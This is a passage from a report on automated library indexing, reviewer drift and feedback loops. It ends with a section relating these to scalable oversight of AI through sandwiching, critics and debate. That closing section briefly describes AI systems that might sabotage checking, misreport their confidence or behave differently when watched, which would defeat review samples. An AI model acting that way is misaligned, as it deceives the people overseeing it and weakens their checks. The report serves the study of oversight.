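A rule can also create new errors. For example, an article about the red flags that lifeguards fly on dangerous beaches might lose a term it needs. To find such cases, the library can run the software on old records with and without the rule, then read the records whose terms change. Rules are also narrow. Wilson's 50 errors from names and terms involved eight different uses of "apple", so a rule about comparing apples with oranges would have corrected none of them.

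Retraining can correct many errors at once. MTIX learned from examples how surrounding words affect meaning, so nobody had to write a rule for each metaphor. But retraining can also change the program's decisions on unrelated subjects, and no one can find the reason for a change by reading a rule. A program trained on human indexing can also learn the indexers' habits. According to Askin and colleagues, MTIX does less well on terms that people used inconsistently.

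Wilson suggests that reports of errors might help NLM train MTIX further. A few dozen reports would probably have little effect among millions of training examples unless NLM gave them extra weight. Too much weight could make MTIX avoid suggesting *Malus* even for articles about apples.

Errors from a neural network may also be harder to trace. The National Library of Medicine says that MTIX can often predict a concept that appears in an article's full text but not in its abstract. If such a prediction is wrong, the abstract may contain no word like "apple" that would help someone find similar errors. A sensible approach is to use rules for urgent, narrow problems and retraining for broad ones, and to test every retrained version on the errors that the rules had corrected.

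Neither repair changes records that are already in the database. Askin and colleagues found that some of MTIA's errors were still there years later. According to a message they cite from a librarians' mailing list, curators leave a term in place unless they are sure it is wrong, and generally add missing terms only within a narrow set. NLM has considered using MTIX to update old records, but only on a limited scale.

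Updating old records would help new searches, but anyone who repeated a published search would get different results. Hundreds of research reviews published while MTIA was in use relied on Cochrane's filter, and nobody knows how many human studies those reviews missed.

### How to run an aggregate audit

The best time to look for correlated errors is before a new program goes into service. The library can run the old and new programs on the same recent records and compare how often each program assigns a given term. Using the same records matters because a term can also become more common when researchers write more about its subject.

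A change in the total number of terms can hide a relative loss. MTIX assigns roughly 1.7 times as many terms per article as MTIA did. To allow for this, divide each term's change by the overall change:

Relative change = (share of records with the term after / share before) / (terms per record after / terms per record before)

If *Female* rose from 20 to 26 percent of records, its relative change would be 1.3 / 1.7, or about 0.76. The term would have become more common, but by less than average. That is a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't prove an error. *Humans*, for example, was already on so many records that it could not have become 1.7 times as common. In a vocabulary of 30,000 terms, an ordinary significance test would flag about 1,500 by chance, so the auditor should start with the largest changes and the most heavily used terms. The auditor should also list separately the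 terms that the software never assigns. Such a list could have exposed the problem with intersex persons.

Averages across all terms are less useful. *Investigating the Impact of the NLM Automatic Indexer on Information Retrieval* (2025) compared 4,302 records in chemistry and genetics and found that human-indexed records had more terms on average. This suggests that the software was leaving terms out, but it doesn't show which terms were missing or whether searchers needed them.

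Next, the auditor should test groups of related records. One method, used by Askin and colleagues, is to take a filter that searchers often use and read a sample of the records it discards. Another is to take a few hundred abstracts, change "men" to "women" and "his" to "her", and run both versions through the software. If the software assigns *Male* to the original abstracts more reliably than it assigns *Female* to the altered ones, it is treating the sexes differently, because nothing else in the abstracts has changed.

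The library should also keep a list of words and phrases known to mislead the software, such as "apple", "red flags", "tackling" and "the elephant in the room", with examples of both figurative and literal uses. Every new version of the software should pass a test on these examples before release. Without the literal examples, a program could pass by never assigning *Malus*.

When the library corrects a systematic error, it should publish the date, the affected terms and the number of records changed. Outsiders have had to build their own change log to reconstruct this information for MEDLINE. A published notice would help someone who has finished a literature search decide whether to run it again.

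Finally, users need an easy way to report errors. NLM takes reports through its Help Desk. A useful form would ask for the record, the wrong or missing term, and the search that turned up the problem. Staff could then search for other records with the same wording and check a sample to estimate how common the error is.

### What searchers do not notice

Searchers notice wrong terms much more easily than missing ones, because an article that lacks a term doesn't appear in a search for it. For the same reason, ordinary users couldn't see the errors in the human-study filter. Askin and colleagues found them only by reading thousands of records that searchers normally discard.

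Reports also depend on who is searching and what they notice. People are more likely to share a funny error, such as a parrot indexed as a Protestant, than a broad term used in place of a precise one. Amar-Zifkin and colleagues note that someone looking for studies of visually impaired people may now have to add broad terms for eye diseases and vision disorders. A librarian who gets used to adding these terms will find the articles and may never report the fault.

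Subjects with few expert searchers get less scrutiny. The scoping review found only one publication that examined indexing quality in a language other than English, which was French, although MEDLINE includes articles in nearly 40 languages. It also found that many medical specialties had never evaluated the indexing of their own literature. A lack of complaints about a subject's indexing is therefore weak evidence that the indexing is good.

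A library can compensate by auditing some terms that nobody has complained about. Each year it could draw 50 terms at random. For each one, it could check 40 records that have the term and 40 that mention its subject but lack it. Forty records are enough to expose a problem as large as the one with *Overdiagnosis*. But a term that was wrong 8 percent of the time, like *Malus*, would have about a one-in-28 chance of showing no errors in the sample.

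## Detecting drift in what reviewers accept

A library's acceptance rate can change over the years although nobody decided that it should. This is one sign of drift, which has three main causes:

- Reviewers' standards change. They may come to trust the software and keep terms they would once have removed, or lose patience with it and remove more.
- The documents or the vocabulary change while the software stays the same, so its suggestions get worse.
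- Reviewers' decisions feed back into the software, because the library uses finished records to train it or to score it.

The acceptance rate cannot separate these causes, and it may not even move. Suppose 60 percent of suggestions are right, and reviewers keep all of those plus a quarter of the wrong ones. A few years later only 50 percent are right, but reviewers now keep 40 percent of the wrong ones:

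Before: 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.70

After: 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.70

The acceptance rate is 70 percent both times, but the share of kept terms that are wrong has doubled, from 14 to 29 percent.

### When the literature changes and the software does not

MeSH gained a *COVID-19* heading during the pandemic, and NLM changed its rules for indexing articles on the disease. In *A Neural Text Ranking Approach for Automatic MeSH Indexing*, Rae, Mork and Demner-Fushman found that whenever their program assigned the new heading, it also added *Pneumonia, Viral*, *Coronavirus Infections* and *Pandemics*, which were no longer needed. They attribute the extra headings to inconsistent and outdated training examples.

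If a reviewer had deleted the three extra terms, their acceptance rate would have fallen even though they had not become any stricter. The software's overall score would barely have shown the problem, because the average F1 score across all articles rose only from 0.694 to 0.698 when the researchers wrote rules to remove the terms. A library should therefore calculate its figures separately for fast-changing subjects.

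### Acceptance rates over many years

Of the library systems described earlier, NLM's comes closest to having a published acceptance rate covering many years. NLM measured precision, the share of its suggestions that appeared in the finished records. Precision differs slightly from a true acceptance rate because it includes articles whose indexers never opened the list of suggestions.

The precision of NLM's suggested terms doubled between 2007 and 2014. Krithara, Mork and colleagues (2023) explain part of the rise in *The road from manual to automatic semantic indexing of biomedical literature*. Around 2010, indexers told NLM that its long lists made them second-guess themselves and go back to the article when they saw an unexpected term. NLM shortened the lists, and precision rose almost immediately from 30 to 50 percent. An acceptance rate can therefore jump because a library has changed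 a setting, even if its reviewers judge each term as before.

By 2022, precision had reached 86 percent, but by then people were checking much less of the indexing. Krithara and colleagues give separate F1 scores for the ways NLM used the software:

| Use of the software | What people checked | F1 score, first and last year |
|---|---|---|
| First drafts, 2011–2020 | An experienced indexer revised each draft | 0.64, 0.77 |
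| Trial of automatic indexing, 2017–2022 | Indexers checked every article, using only the title and abstract | 0.89, 0.88 |
| Automatic indexing, 2019–2022 | Indexers checked a small sample | 0.99, 0.99 |

The software appeared to perform better when people checked less of its work. If nobody changes a record, the software's terms match it perfectly, however bad they are. Krithara and colleagues suspect that this gave automatic indexing a "false boost". Some of the difference is probably real, because the National Library of Medicine (NLM) automated the journals on which its software did well. But when NLM compared the same program with human indexing on about 40,000 articles, the program's F1 score was 0.58. The two tests covered different journals and perhaps different kinds of terms, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of 0.41.

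Long-term comparisons of F1 scores are risky because the standard behind the scores can change. The scoping review *Automated indexing in MEDLINE and the Medical Text Indexer (MTI), 2000–2025* calculates that NLM's score rose 94 percent, from 0.38 in 2007 to 0.74 in 2024. But Krithara and colleagues put the score at 0.86 in 2022. The drop after 2022 probably reflects a change in the standard rather than worse software, since the 2024 figure comes from a comparison with human indexing. The review lists the effects of automated indexing over time among the subjects that still need research.

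### How ZBW's score could rise by itself

ZBW's F1 scores compare the software's suggestions with records that experts finish after seeing those suggestions. Seeing them first could raise the score, as in the following example with invented terms. The publication is about the minimum wage and young restaurant workers.

| List | Terms |
|---|---|
| Software | *Minimum wage*, *Employment*, *Labor market*, *Theory*, *USA* |
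| Expert working blind | *Minimum wage*, *Employment*, *Young workers*, *Restaurants*, *Labor costs* |
| Same expert after seeing the suggestions | *Minimum wage*, *Employment*, *Labor market*, *Restaurants*, *Labor costs* |

The expert finds *Labor market* tolerable and uses it instead of *Young workers*. The software and the expert now share three terms rather than two:

F1 with the blind list = (2 × 2) / (5 + 5) = 0.40

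F1 with the finished record = (2 × 3) / (5 + 5) = 0.60

The software has not changed, but the record is now less useful to anyone searching for research on young workers. If the expert had added *Labor market* without dropping a term, the score would have been 6/11, or 0.55.

A few such swaps could look like real progress. Kasprzik reports that ZBW's F1 score rises from 0.47 to 0.55 when the software can use authors' keywords as well as titles. In the example, making one swap in 40% of the records would raise the average by the same 0.08.

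Suggestions that influence experts to the same extent every year inflate the score by a roughly constant amount. If that influence grows, the score rises, and ZBW could mistake the rise for an improvement in the software.

ZBW has also run two versions of its software in parallel and compared their F1 scores before choosing one. This comparison is fair only if experts see suggestions from both versions equally often. If they see only the old version's suggestions, they will accept some of them into the records, and the new version will score lower for not having made them.

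Agreement between experts can serve as a rough warning level for their agreement with the software. *Get everybody on board and get going* (Kasprzik, 2022) puts agreement between experts at about 30 to 40 percent, without naming the formula. If this is Hooper's measure, it corresponds to an F1 score of 0.46 to 0.57. A score well above that between experts and the software would mean experts agree with the software more than with one another, which would be a reason to test how much they rely on it.

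### When accepted suggestions become training data

ZBW's yearly review in 2020 showed how software can exaggerate a pattern in human indexing. Experts noticed that the software suggested *theory* and *USA* far too often. These were also the most common terms in the human-indexed training records, at 27 and 16 percent. ZBW then blocked *USA* unless the title or keywords mentioned the country, and *theory* whenever the software also suggested one of a list of more specific theories.

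Without those filters, the exaggeration could have grown with each round of training. Suppose *theory* belongs on 27 percent of publications, and the software suggests it 1.3 times as often as it appears in the training records. Reviewers remove some of the surplus, and the library trains the next version on the finished records. The term's share of those records is then:

Next share = 27% + k × (1.3 × current share − 27%)

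Here k is the fraction of the surplus that reviewers leave in. Apart from the starting 27 percent, these numbers are invented:

| Records with *theory* | Reviewers remove half the surplus | Reviewers remove a fifth |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 27% | 27% |
| After one round | 31% | 33% |
| After two rounds | 34% | 40% |
| After three rounds | 35% | 47% |

The share levels off at about 39 percent if reviewers remove half of the surplus, but keeps growing if they remove only a fifth. The threshold in this example is a removal rate of about 23 percent, so even fairly careless reviewers can stop a runaway error, but the term will still be assigned to many publications where it does not belong. Mixing in older training records would slow the process.

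ZBW planned to retrain the software automatically whenever enough new records had accumulated, and wanted to explore having it learn directly from experts' ratings. Information Today reports that OCLC already uses catalogers' choices to help improve later recommendations. The article gives no details, so it is unclear whether OCLC guards against this kind of feedback.

Software can also pass on errors without retraining, by copying terms from similar records. Amar-Zifkin and colleagues found a study of undernutrition among older adults in Ethiopia that MTIA, NLM's previous program, had indexed with *Infant, Newborn*. They think the program copied the term from similar articles, because 275 of MEDLINE's records on undernutrition in Ethiopia concerned infants and only 26 concerned older adults.

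The ratio of infant records to older-adult records was therefore about 11 to 1. If the next 26 studies of older adults got the right age term, the ratio would fall to about 5 to 1, and the program would be less likely to repeat the mistake. If all 26 got *Infant, Newborn* instead, it would rise to almost 12 to 1. This is why the researchers warn against basing later indexing on machine-indexed records, citing work on generative models that learn from their own output.

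Another of NLM's methods could narrow the vocabulary. Krithara and colleagues describe how the older software added or removed terms based on how often each journal had used them over the previous five years. In the journal *Cryobiology*, 89 percent of articles had the term *Cryopreservation*, so the software could suggest it even when nothing in the title or abstract pointed to it. The method raised precision by 4.4 percentage points. But if indexers keep accepting a journal's usual terms, those terms will stay common, and terms new to the journal will have trouble getting established. The average journal used only 999 of the 27,149 headings available in 2014.

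The test with Missouri school plans gives a little evidence that suggestions also narrow the range of topics people choose, but it does not show how a library's vocabulary changes after years of use.

### What MTIX learned from

NLM did not specify in its announcement of MTIX which records from 2007 to 2022 it left out of the training data, but its exclusions were probably similar to those in related work by its staff. Rae and colleagues, who developed the kind of multi-stage ranking method that HHS lists for MTIX, trained on about 10 million articles published after 2006. They excluded records labeled "Automated" or "Curated" because the software's predictions might have biased their indexing. Cid and Mork (2025), in *Enhancing Automatic PT Tagging for MEDLINE Citations Using Transformer-Based Models*, also left out automatically indexed records when they trained a program to recognize publication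 types.

Excluding those records keeps out the most obvious machine errors. It also prevents MTIX from being trained on its own output, since its training records predate it. But the remaining records were still influenced by machines, because indexers could see optional suggestions throughout the period. Krithara and colleagues describe records without a label as indexed "without MTI support", which cannot be true of all of them.

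The labels appeared in PubMed in October 2018, according to NLM Technical Bulletin's *Incorporating Values for Indexing Method in MEDLINE/PubMed XML* (2018), so the exclusion may also have missed machine-written first drafts from before then. In the year to November 2014, only 27,068 of the 673,125 articles that Mork and colleagues counted, or 4 percent, had such drafts. The optional suggestions affected far more records, though probably less strongly.

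Rae and colleagues also found a sign that first drafts influence the people who correct them. For journals that NLM indexed partly by machine, they replaced their new program's predictions with those of the older software. This raised their average F1 score from 0.698 to 0.701, with an increase in all five weekly tests. The increase is surprising because the older software scored only 0.651 across all journals. They suggest that the older software's predictions had biased the indexing of those partly machine-indexed journals. Alternatively, NLM may have chosen those journals because the older software did well on them. Blind indexing of a few hundred articles from the same journals would show which explanation is right.

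MTIX takes the year of indexing into account, so it can learn changes in practice. This helps with new rules, but it could also lead the program to reproduce the indexing patterns of the most recent training years, when indexers had been using suggestions the longest.

NLM stopped routine human indexing in 2022, so it will find it harder to keep machine influence out of future training data. Krithara and colleagues describe a partial solution in which experienced curators hand-index a small set of articles for each term that is new or has changed meaning. The set includes articles where the term would be wrong, so the software also learns when not to use it.

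### Four checks to repeat every quarter

A library can detect drift by repeating four measurements. The sample sizes below are suggestions for a medium-sized library.

**Blind indexing.** Each quarter, the library picks 150 documents at random from those that have been through normal review, and other indexers index them blind. At 15 minutes each, this takes about 38 hours. The library compares the software's suggestions with both sets of records:

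Pull = F1 with reviewed records − F1 with blind records

In the minimum wage example, the pull is 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20. If the software improves, both scores should rise and the pull should stay about the same. If reviewers start to follow the software more closely, the pull will grow. Some pull is desirable because reviewers should accept good terms they would not have thought of, so judges need to check whether the terms that produce the pull are right.

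If F1 scores for single documents have a standard deviation of 0.25, the average for a quarterly sample of 150 documents has a margin of error of 0.04, and the difference between two quarters has a margin of nearly 0.06. A library can detect smaller changes by comparing whole years, since 600 documents reduce the margin for one average to 0.02.

NLM could do this by changing a check it already makes. In 2023, its curators were reviewing a random sample of 100 automatically indexed articles a day. If they indexed five of each day's articles without seeing the software's terms, NLM would have about 300 blind records a quarter.

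To detect drift, the library can give current reviewers documents and suggestions from several years ago, without the earlier reviewers' decisions. Since the documents and suggestions are the same, any change in the decisions must come from the reviewers or the rules. If earlier staff accepted 700 of 1,000 suggestions and current staff accept 780, current staff are more lenient, with an acceptance rate 8 percentage points higher and a margin of error of about 4 points. The library should leave out terms whose rules have changed and documents that a reviewer might remember. It should also compare long-serving staff with newcomers, because turnover can change the average even if nobody's standards have changed.

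**Planted errors of constant difficulty.** At the start, the library prepares a large pool of records, some sound and some with planted errors, and divides it into sets of similar difficulty. Reviewers get a new set each quarter, so they never see the same error twice. The catch rate and the false alarm rate together show whether reviewers have become more reluctant to make changes or worse at recognizing errors.

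The library lists rare terms, such as those it used fewer than ten times in a baseline year. It then tracks their share of all assigned terms, separately for reviewed and blind records. A decline only in the reviewed records suggests that the software is narrowing the vocabulary.

Rare terms are worth watching at the National Library of Medicine, which says its automated indexing generally uses the most specific term available but may choose a broader one depending on how often the specific term occurs. The older software also used some common labels much too rarely. Dividing recall by precision gives the number of times software assigns a label for each time people do. By the figures in Cid and Mork, that software assigned *Multicenter Study* about 41 times for every 100 times that people did, and *Clinical Trial* about four times. A program trained on its output would have had far too few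 examples of either.

### Reading the checks together

| Acceptance rate | F1 with blind records | Old suggestions kept by current staff | Catch rate | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | Same | Same | The software has improved |
| Up | Same | More | Down | Reviewers have lowered their standards |
| Down | Down | Same | Same | The documents or vocabulary have changed |
| Down | Same | Fewer | Same or up, with more false alarms | Reviewers have become stricter |
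| Same | Down | More | Down | The software has got worse and reviewers have lowered their standards |
| Up | Same or down after retraining | Same or more | Same or down | Accepted errors have entered the training data, especially if rare terms are also disappearing |

Real results will often be less clear-cut, since several causes can operate at once. The most worrying row is the one where the acceptance rate stays the same, because a library that tracked only that rate would see no problem.

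Blind indexers can drift too. People who work with suggestions on most days may start to think of the terms the software often suggests, even when none are shown. The measured pull of the suggestions would then shrink, and the library might wrongly conclude that its reviewers had become more independent. To guard against this, it can test each new version of the software on a fixed set of records that people indexed before they had suggestions. For MEDLINE, these would date from before 2002, and for ZBW's current software from before 2020. Such records don't cover newer subjects, so they can supplement fresh blind indexing but not replace it.

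### Repairing drift

If reviewers' standards have changed, the library can show them errors they missed and have them discuss a few disputed records until they agree on how to apply the rules. If the documents or vocabulary have changed, the software needs new rules or examples. Filters like ZBW's work quickly, but Kasprzik calls them tedious and error-prone and considers them temporary.

Feedback is harder to repair, because the library has to know which terms came from the software. MEDLINE's labels apply to whole records, not individual terms, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Attribute*. A "Curated" record with 12 machine terms and one human term therefore gets the same label as one that a curator almost entirely rewrote.

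A better system would mark each term as one of the following:

- suggested by the software and kept by a person
- added by a person who had seen the suggestions
- chosen by a person before seeing any suggestions
- assigned by the software without review

The library should also store the suggestions that reviewers removed, along with the software version that made them. Removed suggestions are useful training examples because they show where the software went wrong.

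Training only on blind-indexed records would be safest, but few libraries could produce enough of them. Blind indexing 600 articles a year, with about 13 headings each, yields about 7,800 examples. MeSH has more than 30,000 headings, so most would not appear even once. A library can still reserve its blind records for testing, which needs far fewer, and use targeted blind indexing for new headings and those the checks have flagged.

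For the rest of the training data, a library could give more weight to terms that people chose before seeing suggestions. It should treat an accepted suggestion as uncertain, counting it neither for nor against the software's choice until someone has confirmed the term independently. If the library simply deleted accepted suggestions from the training records, the software would treat those terms as wrong for the documents concerned and would learn to stop making its best suggestions.

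## What the results can tell us about overseeing more capable AI

An indexer who doubts a suggested term can open the article and decide without help, but someone supervising an AI system that writes software, does research or acts on a computer may be unable to judge its work alone. How far library results apply to such supervision depends on five features of library work: reviewers can do the task themselves, experts can later establish which terms were wrong, the software has no aim of misleading anyone, mistakes do modest harm, and the output is short.

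### How library review differs from harder kinds

Library review is easier than checking code, AI research or the work of an agent (an AI system that carries out a task in many steps), because indexers did the whole job by hand before the software arrived. Programmers can usually write the kind of code they review, but they may not know the rest of the program it has to fit into. A scientist checking AI research may be an expert in only part of it, and an agent can move through several specialties in an hour.

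One library finding will probably still hold for more capable AI: people rely most on software where they know least, as NLM's novices did. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people two-choice questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language, in *Confirmation bias*. Working alone, they were right 55 percent of the time, barely better than guessing. After questioning GPT-3.5, an early chatbot model, they were right 71 percent of the time. The model alone was right 75 percent of the time, so they would have done better to copy its answer every time. By contrast, the three-arm experiment for automation bias works only while some people can still do the task without AI.

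Errors are sometimes harder to establish in library indexing than in other fields. A program can fail a test and a computer can check a formal proof, while a panel of indexers may never agree on whether a history of France needs a term for taxation. But a security hole can go unnoticed for years, other scientists may have to repeat an experiment to learn that its result was wrong, and an AI agent may have made changes that don't appear in any log. In all these fields, an edit rate isn't enough to calculate a catch rate, which also depends on the total number of errors.

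Planted errors can measure oversight in other fields too. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked AI ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings that researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts caught 44 percent of the planted errors and objected to 10 percent of the correct ratings, which gives a d′ of about 1.1. They caught 51 percent of false positives but only 40 percent of false negatives, which fits the idea that what software leaves out is harder to notice. They also changed their own ratings almost as often when the AI was right (17 percent) as when it was wrong (21 percent), so they did not always act on the errors they recognized.

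Indexing software assigns the heading *Football* to a cancer editorial because it has matched the wrong pattern, and its training does nothing to make the mistake look convincing. Oversight is harder when a system has learned what reviewers approve of. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, warns that training on unreliable human feedback can reward output that only looks good. This can happen without any intent to deceive, though the study also considers future systems that might deliberately sabotage the checking.

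In either case, catch rates measured on unintentional errors in library subject headings would be too optimistic. A system that tried to mislead reviewers would also undermine two ways of choosing what to review. Sending people the least confident output works only if the system reports its confidence accurately, and a random sample is representative only if the system behaves the same way whether or not anyone is checking.

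Lower stakes also make the library case easier. A library whose reviewers catch 60 percent of faulty records can look for the rest next year, but if reviewers catch 60 percent of the wrong payments that AI agents try to make, the money from the other 40 percent may be gone. The rule of weighing the chance of a fault against its harm still applies, but irreversible actions need approval beforehand because a later audit can't undo them. High stakes might make reviewers more careful, though the primary care doctors who let faulty drafts through were handling messages in which a mistake can hurt a patient.

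Finally, a MEDLINE record has about 13 terms, while a code change can run to hundreds of lines and an agent's log to thousands of actions. Research papers fall in between, but one sentence can depend on months of work that the reader never sees. Reviewers already have trouble with missing terms, and omissions should be even harder to catch in these larger outputs. For example, a forgotten security check leaves no line in the code for a reviewer to question.

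### A warning or a poor predictor

Most of these differences make errors easier to catch in the library, so its results could serve as a warning. Indexers are trained, they have the document in front of them, and the software is not trying to fool them. If they still miss many clear errors, an engineer reviewing a 400-line change on a deadline probably won't miss fewer. This argument requires the causes of missed errors to be similar in both settings, but the catch rates don't have to match. In any line of work, people can come to trust software that is usually right, or accept a list that looks complete without checking for what is missing.

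One objection to applying these results to more capable AI is that indexing is subjective, so many apparent mistakes are differences of opinion. The work is also repetitive, and the reviewer rarely faces consequences for an error. An engineer, by contrast, has tests that pass or fail and may have to repair whatever breaks. On this view, a low catch rate in a library would confirm that bored people proofread poorly, but we would learn little from it about how motivated experts supervise AI.

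A good study can deal with the subjectivity by planting only errors that every judge calls wrong. Boredom is a more serious objection, but much of the AI output that people have to check in other fields is routine too. The warning is probably the better argument, but it works in only one direction, because a high catch rate on short lists of terms would offer little reassurance about long and complex output. The warning is also still hypothetical, because none of the library systems described earlier has a published catch rate for its reviewers.

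### What happened to code review

Software development gives some idea of whether people keep checking when the work is more varied and the output matters more to them. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the pull requests (proposed code changes) each engineer completed. The company met the goal in ten months, by which time it was labeling about 90 percent of pull requests as AI-authored.

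The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

These shares understate how much more work people did. For every 100 pull requests the company once handled, it now had 310. People reviewed about 211 of those, up from 89, and commented on about 65, up from 39. But the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. Most of the extra human reviews were silent approvals, in which the reviewer accepts a change without comment. The median reviewer gave roughly twice as many silent approvals as before, but still did only about three reviews with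 comments a month.

The usual signs of trouble did not appear. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-authored change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the code base than to open a new feature. Much of the earlier human review may have been unnecessary, but He and colleagues are rightly more cautious, because these measures miss undiscovered defects and code that will be hard to maintain.

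A silent approval is as ambiguous as a "Curated" MEDLINE record whose terms did not change. The company could learn more by having a second engineer fully review each change in a random sample of 200 silently approved ones.

Some evidence suggests that reviewers were not simply approving AI's work without checking it. After the goal was set, AI-authored pull requests were about as likely to get a human review as others by the same developer in the same month, and they received about 9 percent more comments. The evidence comes from one company with unlimited budgets for AI tools and unusual enthusiasm for them, so review may change more slowly elsewhere. Still, its engineers' attention ran short even though their work was more interesting than proofreading subject headings.

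### Sandwiching with students and indexers

The company closed the gap mostly by having software check software. Research on scalable oversight also uses AI, but to help people judge for themselves. To know whether a method works on problems too hard for the people using it, researchers need someone who knows the right answers.

Sandwiching supplies that person. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), an early statement of the approach by Bowman and colleagues, credits the idea to a 2021 proposal by Ajeya Cotra. People who lack the expertise for a task do it with help from a model that knows more than they do, and experts judge the result. The model's ability lies between that of the two groups, hence the name. A library could run such a test in five steps:

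1. It recruits 30 students with no training in indexing and gives them articles from outside their own fields.
2. Each student indexes some articles alone and others with a language model that suggests terms and answers questions. The students may not ask a librarian or look up the existing record.
3. The model indexes every article by itself.
4. Professional indexers judge all the lists without knowing who or what made them, using the coding scheme described earlier.
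5. The researchers study where the students went wrong, change the instructions or the way the model presents its suggestions, and repeat the test with new students and articles.

Bowman and colleagues call each run of such a test the "inner loop" and the repeated attempts to improve the method the "outer loop". In a successful run, students using the model do better than the model alone. Suppose students working alone assign 40 percent of the needed terms, the model assigns 72 percent, and students with the model assign 70 percent. The model has helped the students a great deal, but on this measure the library would do slightly better using the model alone.

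Bowman and colleagues found that, on two sets of hard questions, people who questioned a model in conversation did better than both the model and people working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the data and are less optimistic. On the factual questions, people who went beyond one exchange with the model were less likely to be right. This suggests that some participants answered from their own knowledge when they had it and otherwise copied the model. That strategy works only as long as people know things the model doesn't, which is why the test needs to give students articles from unfamiliar fields.

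Jain and colleagues had online workers check whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. A fact-checking model was right about 87.7 percent of the 1,918 sentences, compared with 75.1 percent for individual workers. But on the 280 sentences where the model's confidence was 62 percent or lower, a majority vote of the workers was right 71.3 percent of the time, compared with 60.5 percent for the model. Leaving those sentences to people and the rest to the model raised overall accuracy to 89.3 percent.

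The researchers then tried nine kinds of help on sentences where the model was unsure. Accuracy on the 280 depended heavily on whether the model had reached the right verdict:

| What workers saw | When the model was right | When the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus the model's reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than with no help |

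Quoted evidence was the only kind of help that significantly improved accuracy on these sentences as a whole. With quoted evidence and several workers voting on each sentence, the combined system reached 91.3 percent accuracy. But when the researchers repeated the experiment with workers who had become more practiced, quoted evidence no longer helped. Showing people the model's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than giving them no help.

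A library could provide the equivalent of quoted evidence by highlighting the passages behind a suggested term without showing the term itself. The sandwiching test could show some students only the passages and others both the passages and the terms. It should run for several weeks, because help that suits a beginner may not suit the same person a month later.

### AI critics

An AI critic looks for faults in another system's output. A critic given the editorial "Tackling Metastasis" and its suggested terms might object that the editorial is not about football and that no term covers cancer. The objection about cancer would be more useful because it points to an omission.

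Most of the evidence comes from code. According to *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), McAleese and colleagues found in 2024 that critic models caught more bugs than unaided people. On code with naturally occurring errors, the models' critiques were preferred to human ones in 63 percent of cases. The critics also reported bugs that did not exist, though a person working with a critic reported fewer of these than the critic alone. This benefit matters in a library, where each invented fault could become a false alarm. But Jain and colleagues note that teams of people and critics did not outperform the critic alone.

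Critics can also miss the same problems. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. AI reviewers raised points that the human reviewers missed, and 81.8 percent of these were correct. But AI reviewers overlapped with one another in 20.9 percent of their criticisms, compared with 3.4 percent for human reviewers, so three AI critics are less useful than three independent ones. If a library's critic was trained on the same records as its indexing software, both might miss the term for intersex persons.

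A correct criticism helps only if someone acts on it. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a trial of AI reviews at AAAI-26, a large AI conference. Of those who answered a survey, 53.9 percent found the reviews useful, but only 13.8 percent said an AI review had changed their view of a paper. Nearly half thought the AI review had missed points a human reviewer would probably have caught.

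A person who cannot judge the original work may be able to judge a criticism of it. Wen, Lou and colleagues tested this with 32 people in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025). Some answered exam questions, others compared two answers and gave their own, and others compared two of those comparisons. On school mathematics, accuracy rose from 66 percent for direct answers to 83 percent at the first round of comparison and 91 percent at the second. Part of this gain came from having more people work on each question, since a majority vote among those who answered directly reached 82 percent.

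When people judged an AI model's work on harder mathematics, the gains were less consistent. They scored 44 percent alone, 69 percent after comparing two of the model's answers and 70 percent after comparing its critiques. With another level of critiques they scored 66 percent, although in a test of this size the drop could be chance. A cataloger might similarly assess two competing critiques of a record without indexing the book from scratch. That would save time, but the cataloger would probably miss any subject that both critiques missed.

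### Debate between models

In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a person decides. Daniels's book on Myanmar would make a good test, with one model arguing for the heading on the Salween Peace Park and the other against it. The debate would show the cataloger a case against the heading that they might not have thought of if they had seen only the suggestion.

Researchers often compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single model argues for an answer that is wrong about half the time. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had 68 people judge claims about COVID-19. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments. In both, people chose between two answers before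 and after reading the arguments:

| Experiment | Method | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | One adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | One adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

In the COVID-19 experiment, debate also protected people from being talked out of correct answers. People with mainstream views switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 22.9 percent of sessions with one adviser and 8.6 percent of debates.

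The 16-point gain that Carro and colleagues report is less impressive than it looks because the debate group started well below the 50 percent expected from guessing. The group finished with 53 right answers out of 92, or about 58 percent, which is compatible with guessing given a margin of error of about 10 points. Other results from the same experiments are more encouraging. A larger group that read a debate before discussing it went from 52 to 63 percent, although this gain was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Combining several people's answers, with extra weight for those who were more confident, brought accuracy to 65.3 percent, but the discussion itself added nothing.

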